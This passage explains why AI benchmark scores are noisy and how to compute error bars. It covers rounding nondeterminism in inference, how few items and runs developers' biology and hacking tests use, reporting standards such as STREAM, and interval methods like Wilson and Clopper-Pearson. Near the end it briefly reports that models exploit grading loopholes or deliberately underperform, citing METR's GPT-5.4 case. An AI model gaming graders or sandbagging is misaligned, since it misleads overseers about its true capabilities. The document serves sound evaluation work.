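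The first two models in the table are small *distilled* reasoning models, trained on the output of a much larger one. They write long answers, and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Both properties make it more likely that rounding will change the text. The lengths of their AIME'24 answers also had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across configurations in BF16.

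FP32 removed nearly all of this variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. The researchers' compromise, *LayerCast*, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the model uses it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the model with the widest spread gave different answers between configurations on fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 problems, compared with more than 90% in plain BF16.

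### The same answer on different GPUs

LayerCast usually makes rounding errors too small to matter, but different types of GPU still add numbers in different orders. Cooper and colleagues found no level of precision, short of exact agreement, at which tokens stop changing. Errors ten times smaller produce one-tenth as many changes.

Their own system, *ReproFuse*, also calculates in FP32, but it fixes the order of the additions in matrix multiplication by the shape of the problem alone. It uses only instructions whose results an international standard defines to the last bit. They compared the methods on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and four tests, which makes twelve combinations. The table shows the share of problems for which at least two GPU types gave different texts:

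| Method | Problems with different texts |
|---|---|
| Plain BF16 | 31% to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0% in eleven combinations, 0.08% in one |

The 0.08% corresponds to a single problem, and its final answer was the same on all three GPUs. The researchers traced the difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

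They also found a difference unrelated to hardware. The standard prompt format for Llama-3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the share of problems with different outputs rose by up to 37.6%, until they held the date constant. An evaluator who compares two greedy runs should therefore first check that the complete prompts are identical.

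### Do larger models behave the same way?

Yuan and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters. Later work suggests that model size alone makes little difference. Fu and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times, batched with different other prompts, and measured how much the token probabilities changed. They changed by about the same amount for Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on four chips from NVIDIA and Huawei.

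Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those in between moved more. This follows from the softmax formula, in which a small shift $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. A logit shift of 0.063 moves a probability of 50% by 1.6 points and one of 99% by only 0.06. A model's answers should therefore be more likely to differ between runs if they are long and the model often has several plausible next tokens, whatever its size.

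The studies disagree about batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller ones.

Many of the largest models with public weights, including Qwen3-235B, are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parts. In principle, a rounding difference could send a token to another part. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, sent one prompt in five batch situations and repeated the test five times. A mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 3.8 different texts per test, while one conventional model produced one and another produced two. But the models also differ in size and family, and Verma did not record which parts the tokens went through.

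The best evidence on scores comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran 500 software repair tasks ten times per configuration. They used their largest model, Devstral-2 (123 billion parameters), through the developer's hosted service. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 points in one harness and 1.7 in the other at temperature zero, compared with 1.1 and 1.5 at temperature 0.2. The spread was not smaller at zero for any of the six pairs of model and harness.

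The standard deviation of 1.7 points is smaller than 9.15 partly because this test is much longer. On 30 tasks with the same mix of difficulty, it would be about 6.9 points, or two tasks. Some of this variation may come from the tools and the environment rather than from rounding.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 240 versions of graduate economics problems, asking each question five times at temperature zero. A model's answer to a question changed between 0.6 and 0.7 times on average over the five tries. The requests went through OpenRouter, which ignores the temperature setting for some models, so some of the changes may come from ordinary sampling. Outsiders cannot run this test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because neither offers temperature zero.

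### How much of this reaches the score

Many changes of wording leave the mark unchanged, and the marks that do change tend to cancel out. Verma changed one part of the serving software at a time and compared the answers to grade-school mathematics questions at temperature zero:

| What changed | Texts that differed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (simple rerun) | 0.9% | not measured |
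| Prefix caching switched on | 34% to 47% | −0.1 to +0.9 points on average |
| Another attention kernel | 39% to 55% | 2.3 points for one model on 256 questions |

With prefix caching, 1.1% to 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong, and about as many or slightly more went from wrong to right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports similar results from repeated greedy runs of four models on 6,596 versions of mathematics questions, in which 1.2% to 2.3% of the marks changed, about equally in both directions.

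These shares make it possible to estimate the noise in a score. Suppose that a share $f$ of the items changes between two runs, in either direction with equal probability and independently of each other. On a test of $n$ items, the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{f/n}$$

| Items that change | 30 items | 50 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 points | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
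| 10% | 5.8 points | 4.5 points | 1.8 points |

The 10% row is close to the mathematics result in *The Winner's Curse*, described earlier. Because the share varies so much between set-ups, an evaluator has to measure it by running the same test twice.

Some differences in serving software change a model's overall accuracy. Verma's *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. It reports that one distilled reasoning model's accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five engines when only the engine changed. Part of that variation came from different default settings, which an evaluator can correct.

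### Testing through an API

An outside tester of a hosted model cannot see the batch size, the number format or the type of GPU, and setting a seed does not control them. Getting two different outputs for the same prompt is therefore not evidence that the provider has changed the model.

Verma distinguishes three standards of reproducibility: identical tokens, stable task results within a set tolerance, and averages that agree within a stated interval. Identical tokens are useful for tracing a software fault or replaying an incident. To check a developer's published score, a tester only needs the averages to agree, and can test this with repeated runs without the provider's help.

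Setting the temperature to zero, known as greedy decoding, can also change a model's expected score. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, repeats this warning from Miller. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly between one third and one, depending on the question. Sampling at temperature 1 gives an average score of 2/3. Greedy decoding gets every question right on which the chance is above one half, so it scores 3/4.

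When a test runs at a non-zero temperature, numerical nondeterminism usually adds very little variation. A rounding error might raise a token's probability from 50% to 51.6%, but the random draw would have picked another token about half the time anyway. The errors also go in both directions from one request to the next, so the pass probability hardly changes.

Fu and colleagues expect rounding to noticeably affect the text at non-zero temperatures, because it can change which token is the most probable. That is true of a single text, particularly if the tester has fixed the seed and expects the same words again, but the evidence suggests that scores are not noticeably affected. Yuan and colleagues also ran AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7, with 16 and then 64 runs in each of six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation of the average score across configurations was 0.6 to 1.7 points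 with 16 runs and 0.2 to 0.9 with 64.

They attribute this mainly to limited precision, but sampling alone could explain it. Chance can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points in the average of 16 runs of 30 problems (480 attempts), and up to 1.1 points with 64 runs. With 64 runs, the model with the widest greedy spread varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). One model had no spread in FP32, which suggests that the researchers reused the same seeds in every configuration. Rounding errors in BF16 would then have made the outputs differ despite the shared seeds, so that each configuration became a fresh sample.

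An auditor who samples at the default temperature and averages over several runs does not need to account for batch effects separately, because the variation between runs already includes them. Averaging does not remove a difference that shifts every request in the same direction, such as one caused by a lower-precision copy of the model or a different inference engine. Traffic may be similar for runs made within a few minutes of each other, so spreading the runs over several hours gives a more representative sample of the service.

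## How many items the tests contain and what reports disclose

Averaging over more items and more runs reduces noise from sampling and rounding, so readers need both numbers to judge a published score. OpenAI publishes the number of items for most of its tests. The number of runs is harder to find, and for some tests readers can only work out a minimum.

### Biological tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers four tests of practical laboratory skill. OpenAI used the same four for GPT-6 Astra in September, but the virology set had shrunk from 350 questions to 322.

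| Test | Items | Fewest runs that fit Astra's score | Experts behind the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 5 | 36 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 3 | 19 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 1 | not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 7 | 12 |

The third column extends the earlier calculation for the virology score to the other tests, because OpenAI's written account of them does not give the number of runs. Astra's 41.36% on ProtocolQA equals 134 correct answers out of 324, or three runs of the 108 questions, and could not come from one or two runs. For TroubleshootingBench, seven runs would be a strange number to choose, so some answers probably earned partial credit or some attempts went missing. Its questions call for short written answers, which a grader might give partial credit.

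The 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench are also not fully independent. Scientists wrote three about each of 52 laboratory protocols, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong.

Refusals further reduce the number of questions that measure what a model knows. Astra scored 63.33% on the tacit knowledge test, or 90.00% with refusals counted as successes. The difference is 16 of the 60 questions, so only 44 measured the model's knowledge. In earlier testing, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology sets. If an evaluator leaves refusals out of the average, as SecureBio does, a 90% refusal rate leaves only 20 scored questions from a 200-question test, and those 20 are probably not a random sample.

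For three of the four tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at or near the 80th percentile of a panel of human experts. That is about the eighth-best score among 36 experts, the fourth-best among 19 and the third-best among 12, so one stronger or weaker participant in the panel of 12 could shift the threshold. For the tacit knowledge test, the threshold is instead 80%, the score the experts get when their most common answer to each question is graded. A typical expert would probably score lower, because a group's most common answers are usually more accurate than its average member's when most members tend to be right.

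To check for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI uses tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. These tests can have more items, but the items come from few sources. The SHP2 test covers 411 variants of a single protein, and the model has to predict the measurements for about half of them. Such a test can measure quite precisely how well a model predicts results for that protein, but not how well it would do on another. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about the threshold for SHP2 and two other new tests, and it calls choosing the threshold difficult. These experts only gave an opinion, while the panels of 12, 19 and 36 took the tests themselves.

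Some newer tests start from even fewer cases. Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), starts from 21 unpublished experimental results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. The model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

### Hacking tests

OpenAI's cards also contain results from Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. The table combines the July and September cards. A dash means the written account gives no number.

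| Test | Items | Attempts per item | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag set | 63 | – | OpenAI |
| CVE-Bench | 34 | 3 | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 5 | OpenAI |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 | – | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | 869 | – | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench | 262 | 4 | OpenAI |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | – | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | 197 to 226 | – | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 or 11 | – | Irregular |
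| Atomic Challenges | 22 | – | Irregular |
| The Last Ones | 1 | 10 | AISI |
| Doing Life | 1 | 10 | AISI |

OpenAI describes no human panel for any of these tests.

Extra attempts make the CVE-Bench average more precise, but they raise the ExploitBench score. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI averaged three attempts at each challenge to measure how consistently the model succeeds. On ExploitBench, where a program checks 16 milestones per challenge, it combined five attempts, and under the July rules a milestone counted if any of them reached it. A model that reached milestones 1 to 4 in one attempt and milestones 1, 2, 3 and 5 in another got 5 out of 16, although neither attempt reached more than 4.

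The last two rows are *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model attacks from start to finish. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in 2 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Doing Life, but it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts at one range give a rough estimate of the pass probability for that range, but almost no information about how much success would vary between networks. Measuring that variation would take more ranges.

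EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports results on AISI's hardest range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6 Astra's score is 100% if the tester drops the interrupted test and 92% if they count it as a failure, so a report has to state how many attempts the tester started and how each ended.

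The number of items can also change between models. Irregular runs FrontierCyber against real software and hardware, and not every device was available each time. It ran 205 challenges on GPT-5.5 and 197 on GPT-5.6 Sol for the July card, and 226 for the September card. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because it had trouble moving the test to its own infrastructure.

Some tests appear in more than one company's reports, but the scoring may differ. Anthropic reports Claude Mythos 5.1's results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, as well as OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Between July and September, OpenAI changed its ExploitBench rules so that a challenge earns full marks if any attempt reaches the final goal. This change and new infrastructure slightly raised the scores.

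### Why the tests stay small

Good items take experts a long time to write. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs in relevant fields wrote down protocols they had personally used in the lab. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to alter at least several steps. They then invented three errors for each protocol and described what would go wrong. Other experts reviewed the questions, and OpenAI recruited 12 more experts for the human comparison. Doubling the test would require another 52 suitable protocols and people who know them.

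Secrecy also makes scores harder to reproduce. OpenAI wrote the tacit knowledge test in-house with the firm Gryphon Scientific and has not published it, which keeps the answers out of future models' training data. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, and 21 of them involve previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI withholds the details while it reports the flaws to the software's maintainers.

Public tests lose value as models learn about them. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the target vulnerability but succeeded with another published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. That three-month window limits how many items the test can contain.

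Each attempt at a long task can take hours of machine time. In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with time limits of two and six hours. If every attempt used the full six hours, a single run of the 869 challenges would take 5,214 hours of machine time, although many attempts can run in parallel. Evaluators can't just shorten attempts to run more of them, because the budget also affects the result. In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI cites an AISI study in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on cyber ranges by up to 59%. At the larger budget, ten attempts at one range can use a billion tokens.

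Outside testers also have little time. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It tested several variants of the model with different safeguards, and each variant needs its own runs.

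Finally, tests become too easy as models improve. OpenAI assembled its 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve a hidden string from a target system, because models had mastered most of an older set. It kept only challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them in July, and by September OpenAI had retired the set along with CVE-Bench. That month it was also considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, still includes TroubleshootingBench.

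Filtering by difficulty leaves fewer items and also distorts comparisons with the model used for the filtering. GPT-5.3-Codex probably scored low on some of the 63 challenges by chance, which is part of the reason they are in the set. If someone ran the same model on these challenges again, it would probably do better than in the results OpenAI used for the selection.

### How much developers disclosed in 2025

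McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard covers the quality of the reporting and does not judge the tests themselves. Several of its criteria concern the numbers in the tables above. A developer should report:

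- the number of items and the scoring method
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- a representative result, such as the mean or the maximum
- a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
- who the human experts were, how the developer recruited them and how well they did

Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who helped write the standard, then applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases two of them rated each test separately before all three settled the differences, and they sent their ratings to the companies for comment. Counting a criterion if any one report met it for any test, the three reports together fully met eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight. No report met the other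 seven, even partly. None of the three contained a sample question, a full account of how the developer had prompted and equipped the model, or a statement of which results would have changed its conclusion.

Reporting on individual tests was worse than these totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Unlike the other two reports, it gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it omitted the human scores that they included, so no report showed both the uncertainty in the model's score and how that score compared with experts' scores.

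The comparison is limited because the researchers chose reports that were already among the most detailed and graded companies against a standard they had helped to write. They also accept that other people could reasonably rate some criteria differently. STREAM's first version covers only part of one of the four risk domains in the framework behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

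### What the 2026 reports add

OpenAI's 2026 cards include several things that STREAM recommends, such as item counts, expert panels and, for some of the hacking tests, attempts per item. The September card also pairs each of Astra's scores on the four laboratory tests with a second score that counts refusals as successes. Irregular's results include the number of challenges solved and tried, broken down by difficulty in the July card, so readers can compute their own margins of error.

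The uncertainty of the biological scores is still hard to judge. In July, the best of the new models scored below the older GPT-5.5 on both the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggested that the tests might be saturated and that "this difference could be due to noise". Noise is plausible for the tacit knowledge test, where a single question is worth 1.7 points. But OpenAI gave no margin of error or number of runs with this explanation, so readers cannot check it.

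Saturation is a weaker explanation for TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring new model, got 48.0%. Scores can saturate at that level if many of the questions it missed have faulty answer keys or if the grader rejects good answers. OpenAI does not say whether it found such problems.

OpenAI tested for noise in other parts of the same card. It used *Fisher's exact test* to compare how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 gave disallowed answers in simulated conversations. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as large would be if both models had the same true rate. OpenAI counted a change as significant if that probability was below 10%, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The September card has 95% confidence intervals for the share of attacks that Astra refused. OpenAI could apply the same methods to its biological scores.

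The July card also includes AISI's margins, such as 95.0% ± 9.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of expert-level hacking tasks. It does not give the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the kind of interval, so readers cannot tell whether the margin allows for luck in the choice of tasks or only for variation between attempts.

Some conclusions rest on comparing two models rather than on a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens its risk summary with the judgment that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Noise in either model's scores can affect such a judgment.

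### What OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report

In the playbook, OpenAI tells outside evaluators to begin with the claim they want to support. The claim may be about the most a model can do, how two models compare under equal conditions, or how well a safeguard resists attack. Each needs a different set-up. A shared harness suits a comparison but may hide abilities that a better harness would bring out.

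Evaluators should describe the tasks, the model with its tools and safeguards, and the budget (tokens, time, cost and number of attempts). Where possible, they should also report the expected cost of one success, because a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. If scores are still rising at the highest budget tested, they should present the result as a lower bound.

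OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for effects that make a score misleading. A model can exploit a loophole in the grading, remember the answers from training, refuse, or deliberately do badly. Some items may be unsolvable because a file is missing. When the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that came from loopholes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Repeating the test and averaging the results would not have revealed that error.

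The playbook's list does not include error bars, however. It calls for enough detail to show what the tasks measure but does not specifically mention the number of items. An evaluator could follow it completely and still leave readers unable to tell whether a three-point difference is more than noise. STREAM partly fills this gap with its criterion on uncertainty and runs. Readers would learn more from the variance of each task's results, which the Princeton researchers wanted NIST to add to its draft guidance AI 800-2.

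### Should developers publish more about hazardous tests?

McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need detailed reports to avoid too much or too little caution. They think this is most urgent for models with public weights, because a developer often cannot undo such a release. They also cite companies that hid or distorted safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated diesel emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years.

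Publishing more can also do harm. Details of a test may help someone misuse a model or draw attention to a dangerous possibility, and published questions can end up in training data. Reed and his co-authors suspect that developers also keep their prompting methods private because these could help attackers or have commercial value. Even a detailed report might not let outsiders repeat a test that used a private model or software.

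As a compromise, STREAM proposes that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a national AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and his co-authors add that a single sample question, with names such as the pathogen's removed, would reveal little but still show readers what kind of test it is.

The risk of misuse is a weak reason to withhold the numbers needed to calculate an error bar. The number of items and runs, the number of attempts lost to technical faults and the size of the expert panel reveal nothing harmful. The number of successes on each item is also harmless if the developer labels the items 1 to 60 instead of describing them. With that list, an outsider who reran the tacit knowledge test could see whether a lower score came from a few more failures on items that the model solves only sometimes,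 or from failures on items that it had always solved before.

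## Computing the error bar of a single score

A reader who knows how many items a test has and how many the model solved can compute a margin of error even if the developer published none. In the simplest case, the test has $n$ independent items, and the model attempts each one once and gets it either right or wrong. All the methods below then need only $n$ and the number of successes, $x$, which give the observed score $\hat p = x/n$.

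The same methods work for $n$ attempts at a single task, where they give an interval for the model's pass probability on that task. With $n$ different items, the interval is for generalized accuracy, so it is too wide for an evaluator who only wants benchmark accuracy. In the earlier twenty-item test, it would be almost twice as wide as that evaluator needs.

This section uses two examples. In the first, GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In the second, which is hypothetical, a model answers 47 of 108 questions correctly, a score of 43.5%, in one run of a test as long as ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

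### The textbook interval

The *central limit theorem* states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the single results. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. This leads to the interval found in most textbooks, which statisticians call the *Wald interval*:

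$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a score is the square root of its variance. For 47 of 108 it is 4.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 34% to 53%. For 2 of 10 it is 12.6 points, and the interval runs from −5% to 45%, although a pass probability cannot be negative. With ten attempts, the lower limit falls below zero whenever the model succeeds once or twice.

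The formula also computes the standard error as if the observed score were the true value. If GPT-5.5's true pass probability were 50%, the standard error would be 15.8 points instead of 12.6, and a result of 20% would be 1.9 standard errors below the true value. That is not unusual enough to rule out 50%, yet the textbook interval stops at 45%.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, corrects this. It contains every possible true value $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from $p$ itself:

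$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For 2 successes in 10, the Wilson interval is 28.3% ± 22.7 points, or 6% to 51%. Its centre is closer to 50% than the observed 20% because the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. The *Agresti-Coull interval* is a shortcut that adds exactly two of each, then applies the textbook formula to the new totals. For 2 of 10, it gives 5% to 52%.

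Wilson's method still relies on the normal approximation. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses the exact probabilities of the *binomial distribution*, which describes the number of successes in $n$ independent attempts with the same pass probability. Its lower end is the pass probability at which the model would get $x$ or more successes only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the one at which the model would get $x$ or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

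$$P(X \ge x \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

For a score of 2 out of 10, the error bar runs from 2.5% to 56%. A model with a pass probability of 2.5% would succeed at least twice in ten attempts about one time in 40, and a model with a pass probability of 56% would succeed at most twice about as often.

The *Beta-posterior interval* comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about the pass probability as a probability distribution and updates it with data. The evaluator starts from a *prior*, the distribution before the test. With a uniform prior, every pass probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After $x$ successes in $n$ attempts, the updated distribution is

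$$\text{Beta}(1 + x,\; 1 + n - x)$$

The 95% credible interval is the middle 95% of the posterior distribution. For 2 correct answers out of 10, that distribution is Beta(3, 9) and the interval runs from 6% to 52%. Unlike a confidence interval, it contains the true value with 95% probability if the evaluator accepts the prior. The similar *Jeffreys interval* adds half a success and half a failure to the observed counts, instead of one of each, and runs from 4% to 50%.

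### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* replaces formulas with simulation. In the plain version, the *percentile bootstrap*, the evaluator:

1. draws $n$ marks at random from the $n$ observed marks, putting each one back before drawing the next
2. computes the average of the drawn marks
3. repeats this many times, for example 10,000
4. sorts the averages and takes the values 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the list

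The bootstrap assumes that the observed marks resemble the population they came from, which is a strong assumption with only ten marks. When an evaluator resamples two successes and eight failures, 10.7% of the resamples contain no successes, so the lower end of the interval is 0%. But the model succeeded twice, so its pass probability cannot be zero.

| Method | 2 of 10 | 47 of 108 |
|---|---|---|
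| Textbook (Wald) | −5% to 45% | 34% to 53% |
| Wilson | 6% to 51% | 35% to 53% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3% to 56% | 34% to 53% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 6% to 52% | 35% to 53% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 50% | 34% to 53% |

With 108 items and a score near the middle of the range, the methods for computing the error bar agree to within about a point, but with ten attempts they differ by up to 11 points at each end of the bar.

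### When the model never succeeds

If a model fails every attempt, $\hat p = 0$ and the textbook standard error is zero. The interval then contains only 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the model can never succeed. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample consists only of failures.

The exact method still gives a useful answer. A model with pass probability $p$ fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

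$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For larger $n$ this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did not finish the range Doing Life in any of ten attempts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a pass probability of up to 26%, which would matter a great deal if an attacker could try again. Showing at the same confidence level that a model's pass probability on a task is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

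The same method gives a lower bound when a model always succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest of the institute's ranges in all 12 attempts, so the lower bound on its pass probability is $0.05^{1/12}$, or 78%.

This one-sided bound puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A tester should choose it before seeing the results. A tester who would otherwise have published an ordinary two-sided interval should replace 0.05 with 0.025, which raises the limit for ten failures from 26% to 31%, the same upper end as the Clopper-Pearson interval. For ten failures, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

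### How often each interval is right

Statisticians judge these methods by their *coverage*, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. For a small test, anyone can calculate coverage by listing the possible results. Suppose a model's true pass probability is 20% and a tester makes ten attempts. The textbook interval contains 20% if the model succeeds between one and five times, which happens 88.6% of the time. The interval misses mainly when the model has no successes, because it then contains only zero. The Wilson and Beta intervals contain 20% for zero to four successes, which happens 96.7% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains 20% in 99.4% of repetitions.

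Coverage does not improve steadily as a test grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that if the true value is 50%, the textbook interval has a coverage of 95.1% with 17 items but only 90.4% with 18. With 17 items, the interval contains 50% for any result from 5 to 12 successes. With 18 items, the interval for 5 successes no longer contains 50%, and 5 successes is still a fairly common result. Even with 40 items, a test length that satisfies the usual textbook rules for using the formula, coverage is only 91.9%. With 100 items, it is 95.2% if the true value is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

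Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage for simulated tests of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in total. They computed the intervals for every dataset and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

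With 100 items, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time, even with 10,000 resamples per dataset. Both methods did worse on shorter tests. The Wilson and Beta intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at all four test lengths, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

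The design favours the Beta interval because the researchers drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is what the interval's prior assumes. Its average coverage therefore has to be 95%. When they instead used accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, the Beta intervals were too wide, though less so for longer tests.

The 92.5% average also hides large differences between easy, medium and hard tests. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 50%, the textbook interval's coverage is 94.3%, which is close enough for most purposes. Most of the shortfall comes from accuracies near 0% or 100%.

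Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, focused on true accuracies between 50% and 95%, with 10 to 250 items. Near the top of that accuracy range and with fewer than 50 items, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes as low as 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets every question right on 36% of 20-item tests, and the textbook interval then has zero width at 100%. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all performed adequately in the study.

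Anglin also found a simple way to repair the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. For a score of 0 out of 10, this widens the interval from a single point at 0% to a range from 0% to 25%. The repair is most useful for measures that have no simple formula.

The newest simulations support the same choice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested intervals on artificial data with pass rates from 2% to 98%, and on small random samples from real benchmark results. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best for answers marked right or wrong. Arawjo recommends Wilson for tests with 10 to 100 items and strongly advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100.

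There is less agreement about Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 items or fewer. But Wilson's coverage can fall well below 95% when successes are very rare, which matters for tests of rare dangerous behaviour. For example, if a model succeeds on 0.18% of items and a test has 100 of them, the model never succeeds in 84% of runs, and the Wilson interval then contains the true value. A single success pushes the lower end just above the true value, so coverage is 84%. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is the safer choice when successes are very rare and a wider interval is acceptable.

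### Is the central limit theorem good enough?

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to compute standard errors for language model tests, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Miller proposes that developers publish the number of questions and put the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. Readers can then get a 95% interval by adding 1.96 standard errors to the score and subtracting 1.96 from it.

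The advice applies only to tests with many questions. The three tests in Miller's first worked example have 164, 2,500 and 5,000. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper for a general audience, likewise describes tests with hundreds or thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues consider specialised tests with far fewer, such as a mathematics competition with 15 problems or MLE-bench with 75 machine learning contests.

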